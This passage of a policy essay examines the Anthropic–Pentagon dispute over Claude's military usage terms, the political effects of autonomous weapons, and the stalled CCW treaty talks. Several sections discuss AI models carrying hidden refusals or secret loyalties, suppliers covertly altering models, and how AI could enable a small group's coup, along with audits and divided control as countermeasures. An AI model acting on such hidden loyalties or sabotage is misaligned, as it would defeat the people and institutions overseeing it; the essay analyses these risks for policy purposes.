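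Testing cannot rule out an unwelcome refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses one legitimate military request in every 10,000. Testers who tried 5,000 typical requests would have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no refusal. A designer who wanted to hide a refusal could make it rarer.

But any supplier could do this, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The Pentagon's best reply is that Anthropic had a motive other suppliers lacked, because it had announced which uses it considered wrong. That is weak evidence, since a company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed.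 If Michael believed that, it is hard to understand why he was still trying to agree a contract two days after writing his memorandum.

Lin thought Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude was also inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. I find this less convincing, because an army can badly need a product from a supplier it distrusts, and needing it makes the distrust more worrying.

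### What "all lawful uses" would allow

No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main limit is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires such weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that this can mean judgment about when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The radar-hunting munitions described earlier could therefore comply if the commander chose the area and the hours carefully, even though nobody approves each strike.

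The directive also requires realistic testing, a legal review, and approval by senior officials both before development and before use. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three officials who must approve development. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against very fast attacks are exempt from this senior approval, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

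The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, and it has to notify Congress of changes but does not need its consent. An agreement OpenAI signed with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 still cited the January 2023 version, which suggests that Hegseth's January order had left that text in place. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" accepts whatever the directive permits, now or after a revision.

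Anthropic's restriction on weapons was stricter, because it excluded uses that the senior officials could approve. If their review works well and Claude is as unreliable as Amodei says, they would reject Claude for autonomous weapons anyway, and the restriction would make no difference. It matters when the officials and the company disagree about reliability, or when somebody waives the review. Amodei's objection to surveillance instead concerns the law itself. Agencies can lawfully obtain many separate records about a person, and a model that combines them could reveal far more than legislators expected.

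The restriction on weapons was also narrower than the public argument suggested, because it did not forbid decision-support systems as such. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. If a model proposed targets and an officer approved each one, the attack might well fall outside "lethal autonomous warfare", even if the officer checked each name as hurriedly as one in Gaza said he did. Anthropic's terms would then have protected people from weapons that attack without approval, but would not have covered attacks where the officer's approval made no difference.

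### The case for the government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a company's chief executive over his views on war. People who approve of Anthropic's restrictions might object to those of another supplier. In 2022, when Ukraine was fighting for its survival, Elon Musk, a private citizen, refused its request to extend his company's Starlink service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

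Restrictions can also accumulate. If an operation depends on 20 suppliers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to it, the chance that at least one objects is about 64 per cent. Such an army could do only what all its suppliers found acceptable, and it might discover this limit in the middle of a war.

Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions. If a swarm of drones were approaching a base, no commander could reasonably wait for an executive to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. But even an occasional exception by telephone is a bad idea, and probably worse for a commander than a fixed ban, because the commander can plan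 around a ban and choose other software in advance.

These arguments show that the Pentagon should be able to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from another supplier, which nobody in the case disputed. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. To justify a blacklist, the government needs a reason why ordinary purchasing decisions would not be enough.

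The strongest such reason is that a subcontractor making weapons might build Claude into its design software or into the weapon, and the Pentagon might learn only later that it could not use the result as it wished. Michael made a similar point to CNBC, asking who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". This risk justifies keeping Claude out of projects where the restrictions might cause trouble, and perhaps making contractors declare where they use it, but not forbidding a manufacturer to buy Claude for its payroll department, as Hegseth's announcement did. Michael also told CNBC that Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for "weapons development" and "battlefield management", which is much broader than the two restrictions described in the court record.

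### The case for the supplier

A maker learns how its product fails before the customer does. Lin notes that large language models can behave in ways their trainers did not intend, and that the danger grows when they act with little supervision. If Anthropic's tests showed that Claude was too unreliable to choose whom to kill, supplying it for that purpose would make the company partly responsible for the deaths. Simpson and Müller's argument about adults who arm children also applies, since it is negligent to give a task to something that is not competent to do it.

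A supplier's warning about a model's limits protects only people who can act on it, and civilians near a target cannot. The Pentagon could answer that a warning is enough, because it tests every model itself and Sparrow accepted that programmers who warn the buyer about a weapon's limits pass the responsibility on. But the civilians are in the same position as pedestrians below a crane. If a crane can safely lift five tonnes and a builder wants to lift ten with it over a busy street, the company that hires it out should refuse even if the builder has read the manual and accepts the risk, because the pedestrians have not accepted it.

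The analogy is limited because the builder can wait for a bigger crane, while an army may be choosing between an imperfect weapon and tired soldiers who make more mistakes. A manufacturer that knew only its own weapon's error rate might refuse to sell one that would make fewer wrongful attacks than the soldiers it replaced. Anthropic knows how Claude behaves in its own tests, but the Pentagon knows what it would use instead of Claude, and much of that information is secret.

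Neither side can therefore judge the use well alone. They could agree on a test, run by outside examiners with security clearance, and the restriction would end once Claude met an agreed error rate in realistic conditions. A restriction based on unreliability should have some such way of ending. If it has none, Anthropic is objecting to autonomous weapons as such, which it is entitled to do, but it should then defend the objection as a moral one. The restriction on surveillance could not end this way, because a more capable model would make mass surveillance worse.

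Anthropic's supposed veto was weak in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. Anthropic might therefore never have known if the Pentagon had broken its promise. Its main power was to refuse the next contract, and the designation made that refusal expensive. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Lin's injunction limited the damage, and in November Anthropic went public in a record stock market listing. A small company that sold software mainly to the military might not have survived long enough to win in court, so its managers would have good reason to accept the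 Pentagon's terms.

### What OpenAI accepted and what Google's employees refused

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government cut off Anthropic. Its published terms permit use for all lawful purposes. They bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, this clause may rule out very little. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI claimed were "safety theater", according to a leaked memorandum cited in Lin's order.

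OpenAI replied to such criticism by saying that its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, with its own safety software and cleared staff involved. If that is how the arrangement works, OpenAI could have more practical control than Anthropic had, despite its weaker wording. A drone that loses its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. But the model could still be used for targeting, by choosing targets and sending them to drones before they take off. The protection also lasts only as long as OpenAI and the Pentagon both want to keep the arrangement.

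xAI, Musk's AI company, had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's standard of all lawful use. With several capable suppliers, one company's refusal mainly changes which model the military uses. The refusal can still matter if the alternatives are worse or if switching takes months, and the Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude. But if the replacement is less reliable, the people near its targets may be in more danger than before.

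Employees can sometimes change what their company is willing to sell. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. About a dozen employees resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees' objection was broader than Anthropic's later one, because Maven was a decision-support system and people still chose the targets.

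Maven continued with other companies and developed into the Maven Smart System, the targeting programme mentioned earlier. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The employees' protest had kept Google out of the project for several years, which is a real result for people whose only power was to withhold their work. It worked partly because Google earned very little from the military and needed engineers who could easily find other jobs. A company that depends on defence contracts would find it easier to replace protesting engineers than to replace its military customers.

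In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed in support of Anthropic, which makes the dispute harder to describe as the armed forces against Silicon Valley. A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the Pentagon. The same court record shows no other supplier refusing the new terms, although several technology trade associations supported Anthropic's lawsuit.

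The Pentagon would find it much harder to avoid a restriction that every supplier adopted. Competitors are unlikely to agree on one while each can win contracts by dropping it, and an agreement not to sell might also break competition law. Congress could impose the same limit on all of them by statute. A statute would answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude the uses Anthropic had refused to allow.

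## Armies that need fewer soldiers: public consent and control of force

A statute on autonomous weapons would work only if legislators could still control the armed forces. Part of that control has always come from the number of people a war requires. To fight a war, a government must persuade the public to accept deaths, officers to pass on orders and soldiers to carry them out, and any of them can refuse. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dumouchel, 2021) argues that the debate about who is responsible for a machine's mistakes has distracted attention from how such weapons affect the armies and states that use them.

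### When a war costs few lives at home

Walsh and Schulzke (2018) write in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose. Leaders who expect this have a reason to avoid a war or end it early. If machines replace some soldiers, fewer families lose someone, fewer voters object, and leaders risk less by attacking.

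The same change affects negotiations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger state would expect to win 60 by fighting, but a war would cost each side 20. It therefore gains from any settlement that gives it more than 40, and the weaker state gains from any that gives the stronger one less than 80. If drones cut the stronger state's costs from 20 to 5, it will refuse anything below 55. The two can still settle between 55 and 80, but they have less room to agree, and the weaker state may have to give up more to avoid a war. Walsh and Schulzke expect costs to fall most when the enemy can neither shoot down the drones nor easily hit back, as was true of many of the militant groups the United States has attacked with drones since 2002.

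Dumouchel worries more that governments will fight wars without public debate than that wars will become easier to start. In Libya and Syria, several countries sent small special forces units that could call in powerful automated weapons and left most of the ground fighting to local militias. He calls these "politically silent wars", because few of the intervening country's soldiers die and many of its citizens never learn that it is fighting.

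### How much drones change public opinion

Ordinary polls are little help in testing this because, as Walsh pointed out in The American Prospect, they measure whether people support drone strikes, not why. For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Amazon's online labour market and had them read about fictional conflicts. In each, the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, chosen at random. Its aim also varied between fighting terrorists, protecting a population, restraining an aggressive state and helping an ally against an internal enemy.

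Participants were more willing to start a war using drones, whatever its aim. But the increase was fairly small, comparable to the difference between men and women, and Walsh and Schulzke doubt that it would usually turn a majority against war into a majority for it. The increase matters most when the public is closely divided. A hypothetical rise of five percentage points would create a majority if 47 per cent already supported the war, but would bring support to only 35 per cent if it started at 30.

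The experiment measured people's first reaction to a conflict they had just read about. It could not measure the loss of support that builds up over years of casualties, where replacing soldiers might matter most. It also could not test Dumouchel's fear of wars that the public is unaware of, because every participant had been told about the conflict.

It also concerned drones with remote pilots. Replacing a pilot in Nevada with software would save almost no additional lives, so autonomous drones would probably weaken public resistance only slightly more than remotely piloted ones. Machines that replaced infantry could have a much larger effect, because infantry usually suffer most of an army's casualties.

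The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues measured approval of military technology, which is different from support for a war. In January 2026 they asked 9,000 respondents how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Even the least popular use, a fully automatic system that destroys enemy units, had an average rating at or above the midpoint of 4 in every country except Britain, where it was 3.89.

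People who thought AI was good for society approved more of its military uses. Among otherwise similar people, each point on the seven-point scale of perceived benefits went with 0.45 points more approval across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall approval. It predicted lower approval of the fully automatic system, but belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor.

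These figures suggest that public distaste alone will not keep such weapons out of armies, but they are weak evidence of whether the public would support more wars. A Finn could want automatic defences along the Russian border and oppose attacking anyone, while an American who dislikes the weapon could back the war in which it is used.

Strong public opposition can also fail to prevent a war. In a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman wants to extend meaningful human control from the use of a weapon to the decision to go to war. Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which went ahead despite huge demonstrations around the world. But most Americans supported the invasion when it began. Their government had won them over, partly with false evidence of Iraqi weapons, even though the war would endanger many thousands of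 American soldiers. The risk of casualties is therefore an unreliable check on going to war, even when the soldiers are human.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Suchman also describes how Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, tried to stop that war by leaking an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegates, whose votes could have given the invasion legal cover. The leak did not prevent the war. When the government prosecuted Gun, her lawyer threatened to challenge the war's legality in court, and the government dropped the case in 2004. An agency that used software for translation would employ fewer people who could leak such a request.

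Soldiers' refusal to obey matters most when a government turns its army on its own people. In August 1991, hardliners trying to seize power in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. But when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

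A president can replace one general who refuses an order, but not most of an army. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one soldier in 50 would obey an order to attack parliament. In an army of 100,000, the president could find 2,000 such soldiers, and the other 98,000 could stop them. If each of the 2,000 could direct 50 armed machines, the president would have a force of 100,000 machines, and the other soldiers' refusal would do much less to prevent the attack.

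A remotely controlled drone needs a pilot to fire the missile and a sensor operator to hold a laser on the target, and either can stop if children walk out of a nearby school. An autonomous drone needs neither person. Dumouchel thinks it changes little whether an army uses these weapons fully autonomously or keeps a person involved. That seems right about casualties, but the choice does seem to affect whether anyone can refuse to carry out a strike.

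A better reply, from his own account, is that autonomous weapons increase the number of people involved in an operation, because they need mechanics, data analysts, radar operators and staff to set their objectives. He calls these people "absent warrior combatants", and in principle all of them could refuse to work. But a mechanic who arms a drone may not know whom it will attack, while a soldier sent into a square can see the crowd. Technicians could still halt a long campaign by refusing to maintain the machines, but they would have much less chance of stopping a coup that was over in a day.

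### Small crews and AI-enabled coups

These weapons also let senior leaders intervene directly in a distant operation without relying on "subordinates, who may be... insubordinate", as Dumouchel puts it. In his view, responsibility moves up to people whom nobody can realistically put on trial, which he calls an accountability gap. If a foreign helicopter crew kills someone in Pakistan, Pakistan might capture and try the crew. After a drone strike, the only people left to charge are the American president and his top commanders, who can claim the strike publicly because they have nothing to fear from a Pakistani court.

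He also expects a small elite, some of it employed by private companies, to replace armies of ordinary citizens. He thinks a wide gap between specialists in violence and everyone else has historically been bad for democracy.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have always needed many people to cooperate, and that sufficiently advanced AI could remove that need. They describe three ways a small group could then seize power in its own country. A head of state might have military systems built to be openly loyal to him instead of to the law. An officer or a company insider might build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to obey the law until the coup. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack their opponents and design weapons. Company executives could attempt the last two without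 holding public office.

Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on how earlier coups worked and on what AI may become able to do. Today's armed drones could kill a minister, but they could not occupy a television station for a week, repair themselves or make civil servants come to work. An army that bought from several suppliers would also be harder to compromise in secret. However, Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the other units stayed out of the fight. A few hundred machines might help keep those units in their barracks by threatening any that left.

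### The case for sparing soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser, one of the three who objected that machines cannot act for the right reasons, argued in 2010 that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted drones when they can do a pilot's job equally well, because it is wrong to order someone to take a deadly risk that achieves nothing. Keeping soldiers in danger so that voters will hesitate before the next war would make them hostages for politicians' good behaviour. Dumouchel agrees that fewer deaths are good but regrets that they also reduce opposition to badly justified wars.

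Fear of casualties can deter governments from good wars as well as bad ones. A government may let a massacre abroad continue because its voters will not accept the deaths of their own soldiers. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that drones could make it easier to begin a rescue, though air strikes alone may not stop killers on the ground.

A democracy under threat has a further argument for autonomous weapons. Taiwan could never match the number of soldiers China can recruit, and its citizens would lose political control altogether if China conquered them. Jungherr and colleagues found higher approval of military AI in Taiwan and China than in the other countries they surveyed. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia approved of it slightly more. Weak public resistance to fighting is hardly a problem while a country is defending itself against invasion, but it becomes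 dangerous afterwards, because the weapons will still be there when a less scrupulous government takes office.

Machine records may replace some of what soldiers would have witnessed, but governments can keep those records secret. Dumouchel, citing Christian Enemark, notes that secrecy about drone strikes is a political choice. A soldier who takes part in a massacre can talk to a journalist years later, whatever his government wants, while a video reaches the public only if somebody with access releases it. When a few leaders control the weapons, they will probably control the videos too.

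### Who would control the safeguards

The most direct way to replace the check that soldiers' deaths provide is to require the legislature to approve the use of force. Existing laws can fail here because they rest on the assumption that fighting puts soldiers at risk. The American War Powers Resolution generally requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because it involved no American ground troops and little danger of American casualties. In 2025 the Trump administration reportedly made a similar argument about its strikes, largely by drone, on boats suspected of smuggling drugs.

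A better law would apply based on how much force the government uses and whom it attacks, regardless of the danger to its own side. It would also require the government to tell legislators about operations that their voters have not noticed. Even then, legislators might approve a bad war. Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq in 2002, and the House of Commons backed it in March 2003. Suchman would go further by dismantling the institutions that profit from continuing wars and holding leaders accountable for starting them, but she does not say who would do this.

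Davidson and colleagues propose that governments require military AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. This resembles Arkin's governor, which blocks attacks that break the rules of war, but it requires political judgments, which are often harder than judgments about those rules. An order to shell parliament is plainly unlawful, but after a disputed election two people might both claim to be president, and the machines would have to obey one of them or neither. If they obeyed neither, the country might have no defence against an invasion, and the side with more human soldiers would have the advantage at home.

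A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. The machines could be built to use force inside their own country only if two separate institutions, such as a court and the legislature, authorised it. They could still fight an invader at the border. But the rule would need an exception for invaders already inside the country, and a president planning a coup would have a strong incentive to falsely claim an invasion in order to use it.

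Whoever can program the software to refuse to take part in a coup can usually change that programming too. If the defence ministry controls the updates, a president could have the refusal removed before ordering a coup. If the supplier controls them, it could add refusals that no legislature has approved, which is similar to what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose dividing control of military AI among several people, buying it from more than one supplier and having outsiders search it for hidden loyalties. These measures would deliberately restore part of the check that a large army provides simply by needing many people's consent.

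The outsiders would need protection as well. A minister can dismiss an auditor who works for the ministry, so the legislature would have to appoint its own inspectors, with security clearance and access to the weapons' software. These inspectors would have to repeat their checks after every update, because an update could remove the refusal without changing anything an operator would notice.

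## The Geneva talks: why there is no treaty

Inspectors who work for one legislature can check only one country's weapons. A treaty could set the same limits for many countries. Diplomats have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but they have not yet agreed to negotiate it.

The CCW consists of a short framework agreement and separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Limits on autonomous weapons would need a new protocol, which would bind only the states that joined it. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal to discuss a subject, negotiate on it or adopt a particular wording.

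Defenders of the consensus rule usually say that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. These states could decline to join a protocol, but they probably still want a veto because a protocol would put pressure on them even if they stayed out, through public opinion and through allies and suppliers whose governments had joined.

### From informal meetings to an agreed text

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, member states agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. After three years of such meetings, they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the states told the Group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The final phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, so governments could accept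 the task whether or not they wanted one.

The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 from states' proposals and kept revising it. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the Group adopted the result by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members (just over half the membership), had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

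### What the Group agreed

The text defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In den Bosch explained how he reads the definition in a session that the United Nations transcribed automatically. On his reading, a weapon apparently falls outside the definition if the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as one enemy formation, but falls inside it if they specify only a class of targets and the weapon chooses among them.

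On this reading, the definition covers the radar-hunting munitions, because the army gave them a class of lorry to look for. It does not cover a Ukrainian drone that follows the lorry its pilot marked, until an update lets the drone find a replacement target. DevDroid's machine guns are a less clear case, because they do not fire automatically but could if the company enabled it. The reading is also only the chair's. Colombia wants future talks to build on it, while Turkey said the definition was descriptive and did not prejudge later understandings.

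The day before adoption, the main prohibition covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use in line with the laws of war, and using such weapons was already unlawful.

The text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that armies comply with the law. Earlier drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the United States called this a new term that the laws of war do not require. Greece preferred the earlier word order but told the Group that it could accept the new one, since the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate described it as control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". A commander who chose the area and the hours and then left the weapon alone could claim to have exercised control indirectly, so the text does not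 settle how much control is enough.

The measures on risk start from the requirement that people can understand how a weapon will behave and what effects it will have in different circumstances. The draft of 3 September also called for testing in realistic simulations, and for steps against unintended bias in the software and automation bias in its operators. The agreed text affirms that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Sparrow would agree, but he asked which human could fairly be held accountable instead, and the text leaves that question to each state.

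### What disappeared in the last week

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September. Delegates went through most of it in open session, then took the disputes into closed meetings. The requests below come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that afternoon. The losses come mainly from delegations' statements the following week.

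| Provision | Objections on the public record | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that nobody may lawfully use | Some delegations, which the chair did not name, rejected "shall" | The chair dropped it on 3 September |
| Weapons should be adequately reliable, predictable and traceable | The United States asked to delete it, with Israel's support | Gone |
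| A new legal review after a weapon is modified | The United States could not accept it | Gone |
| Ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit | The United States wanted significant changes | Gone |
| "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use" | Russia wanted "must not be used" | Weaker wording |
| A human must authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets | None in open session | Gone |

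Three of the deletions match objections the United States made in open session, and no other delegation's requests match as many. This does not prove that the American objections caused the deletions, because delegations made the final deals in private.

In den Bosch explained the first deletion that morning, according to the United Nations transcript. Some states regarded "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked turning existing duties into advice, so he left the matter for future negotiations. Germany, Austria and Ireland regretted the deletion. Without that paragraph, the prohibition covers the commander who uses an unlawful weapon but not the firm that makes and sells it.

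The dispute over "traceable" matters most for finding out who was responsible. A speaker from Nottingham University defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Israel objected that it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to the laws of war. Turkey objected to "predictable", arguing that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a learning system or a human operator. Pakistan answered that it was not asking for absolute predictability and would accept a qualifier, but could not see how to ensure accountability without traceability. Pakistan's answer seems right. Turkey had asked only for a word such as "reasonably", which would have been easy to add.

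Without the provision for review after modifications, the gap shown by the Ukrainian example of a software update remains. Britain pointed out real flaws in how the provision was drafted. Brazil recalled that the United States had itself once suggested wording about substantial changes in the circumstances of a weapon's use, which might have offered a solution.

### The Review Conference

Members hold a Review Conference every five years, and the one that opened on 16 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the text. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and members never held the planned formal review of the convention.

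They reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Anews reports that the Group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. It is due to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the path to a binding treaty was "still open". Human Rights Watch called the result "pushing the can down the road".

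Press accounts differ on who is to blame. The Guardian, as relayed by LB.ua, describes Russia as actively dragging out the talks and the United States as also unwilling to accept binding rules. The News International lists the United States, Russia and Israel together as opponents. The Russian and American positions are easier to tell apart in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting. Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. The United States did not reject a treaty there, but asked for a mandate of several years, more meeting time and further work on how existing rules apply.

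The November mandate closely resembles the American request, so it seems that Russia did more to hold up the conference but the United States had more influence on the outcome. Decisions required consensus, so either country could have blocked a negotiating mandate alone, and each could leave some of the objecting to the other.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia holds that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons have big advantages that can reduce the harm of war. It accepts that humans must control them but wants each state to choose how. The United States wants the Group to spell out existing rules, and measures that help armies follow them, without adding new standards. Israel stressed that the agreed text leaves open what form any instrument would take.

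China said less, but it supports developing rules for new technologies within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2022 it had proposed banning a narrow class of weapons, including those that nobody can stop after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would hardly constrain them.

Austria argued that the technology is moving too fast for another round of discussion, and that without common rules a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Campaigners add that armies will find it harder to give up these weapons once they depend on them. In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots accuse some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

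The proposed ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit was dropped, although ICRC (2026) regards it as a restatement of the rule against indiscriminate attacks. Governments that consider existing law sufficient should have little reason to oppose writing down what it requires, so those that agree that the law applies evidently disagree about what it requires.

States that resist negotiating can fairly reply that a loosely worded summary can create duties nobody accepted. A court might read "predictable" strictly and condemn a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the artillery it replaced. But careful drafting could address this danger, so it is hardly a reason to avoid negotiating.

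### The veto, the chair's draft and "killer robots"

The dispute over the word "prohibited" shows how consensus favours whoever objects. Russia wanted to replace it with "must not be used", which it described as a change of style, and India sympathised. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru all wanted to keep the stronger wording because they favour one tier of prohibitions and another of regulations. In den Bosch stopped the discussion, saying that they risked hearing 41 statements. The next day Turkey listed the same paragraph among those that used "must", so Russia apparently got its way, although it would have lost a vote.

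As chair, In den Bosch had what Lukes described as the power to set the options. For more than two years the delegates argued over his draft, and anyone who wanted something else had to persuade the Group to change it. He chose which disputes to move into closed meetings and which paragraphs to drop before the last discussion began. But he needed every member's consent, so he had to anticipate what the most reluctant would refuse. A reluctant state can therefore shape a text without using its veto. In den Bosch had also said in March, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, that he would leave the next steps to the Review Conference. This kept the question of a treaty away from the experts who knew the subject best.

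Procedure can stop a proposal without anyone arguing against it. The members' annual meeting in November 2025 was planned for three days but lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate, and the meeting's president had accepted the job on the understanding that it would be short. A year later, disputes about procedure took up much of the Review Conference. Campaigners complain that states also excluded them from many of its discussions, which makes it harder for voters to learn what their government opposed.

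Campaigners have no vote, but they have tried to shape what people consider normal. The name "killer robots" makes these weapons sound monstrous before anyone has heard an argument, and India's delegate warned in September against stigmatising new technologies. The name has attracted attention, but it suggests a walking machine, while the weapons in question include foam aircraft and ships' guns. A minister could sincerely deny having any killer robots while buying drones that search for lorries. Jungherr and colleagues' survey suggests that the name has not turned the public decisively against these weapons either.

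### Why lasers and landmines were easier

In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers, which few armies thought they needed. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and mark targets. If a ban on autonomous weapons also depended on what a weapon was designed for, it would be easy to evade. A manufacturer could say that it had designed its drone for reconnaissance and that the ability to attack was secondary. Defining the weapons by what they can do would prevent this, but the ban would then cover many weapons that armies already use and value, which would make consensus harder.

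Talks that required consensus produced only tighter restrictions on landmines, so in 1996 Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside those talks. Fourteen months later, 122 states signed the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but the states that did destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and the open trade in them almost ended.

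Campaigners against landmines could point to decades of maimed civilians, and most armies could manage without the weapon. Autonomous drones that resist jamming are much more useful to an army at war. The mine ban has also weakened as governments have felt more threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have left it since 2025, citing the danger from Russia. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to persuade states like these.

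### The routes that remain

The CCW is the only forum in which the major military powers have said they will keep talking. The most likely result in 2028 is a document that restates the laws of war and recommends good practice. It could be useful even if it were not binding. States are already barred from using indiscriminate weapons, so a binding text that only repeated this ban would change less than a voluntary one that led armies to keep records and review their updates. Norway and Switzerland are open to combining binding rules with softer ones. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which covers conferences on new protocols, but a reluctant state would have little reason to give up its veto there.

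No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind anyone. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. A month later in Geneva, somewhat more than 95 spoke up for a treaty, by the campaigners' count, which suggests that voting for a resolution is easier than pressing for a treaty. An earlier Assembly resolution, 80/57, reaffirmed that armies must not use weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, which hardly any government disputes.

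The UN General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote, without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, and 154 states voted for it within a week. The Assembly could adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons the same way, but it could not oblige any state to join. The United States, for example, signed the arms trade treaty but never ratified it.

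Willing states could instead negotiate a treaty among themselves, as they did over mines. Singapore also hopes for binding rules but doubts that a treaty would be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons. The first members would probably be states with little need for such weapons. Ukraine has said that it would support or accept a protocol, but it would take a great risk by giving up weapons that Russia kept. A smaller treaty could still stop companies in member states from making or exporting banned weapons. It would do less to stop the supply of components, which have reached Russian drone makers despite sanctions.

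National rules are the quickest route because they don't require agreement in Geneva. A parliament could require a legal review after every update that changes what a weapon may attack. It could also set conditions when the army buys weapons. According to a notice on UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office's page for the talks, this is when armies specify how people and machines will work together. But a later government can repeal such rules. The United States and India both proposed that states compare their practices. This would be a modest gain, because outsiders would learn what each government means by human control.

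### Checking what software does

A ban on autonomous weapons could be harder to verify than a ban on landmines, which inspectors can watch a state destroy. A drone that locks onto a target chosen by its operator may differ from one that searches for its own targets only in its software, which an engineer can change.

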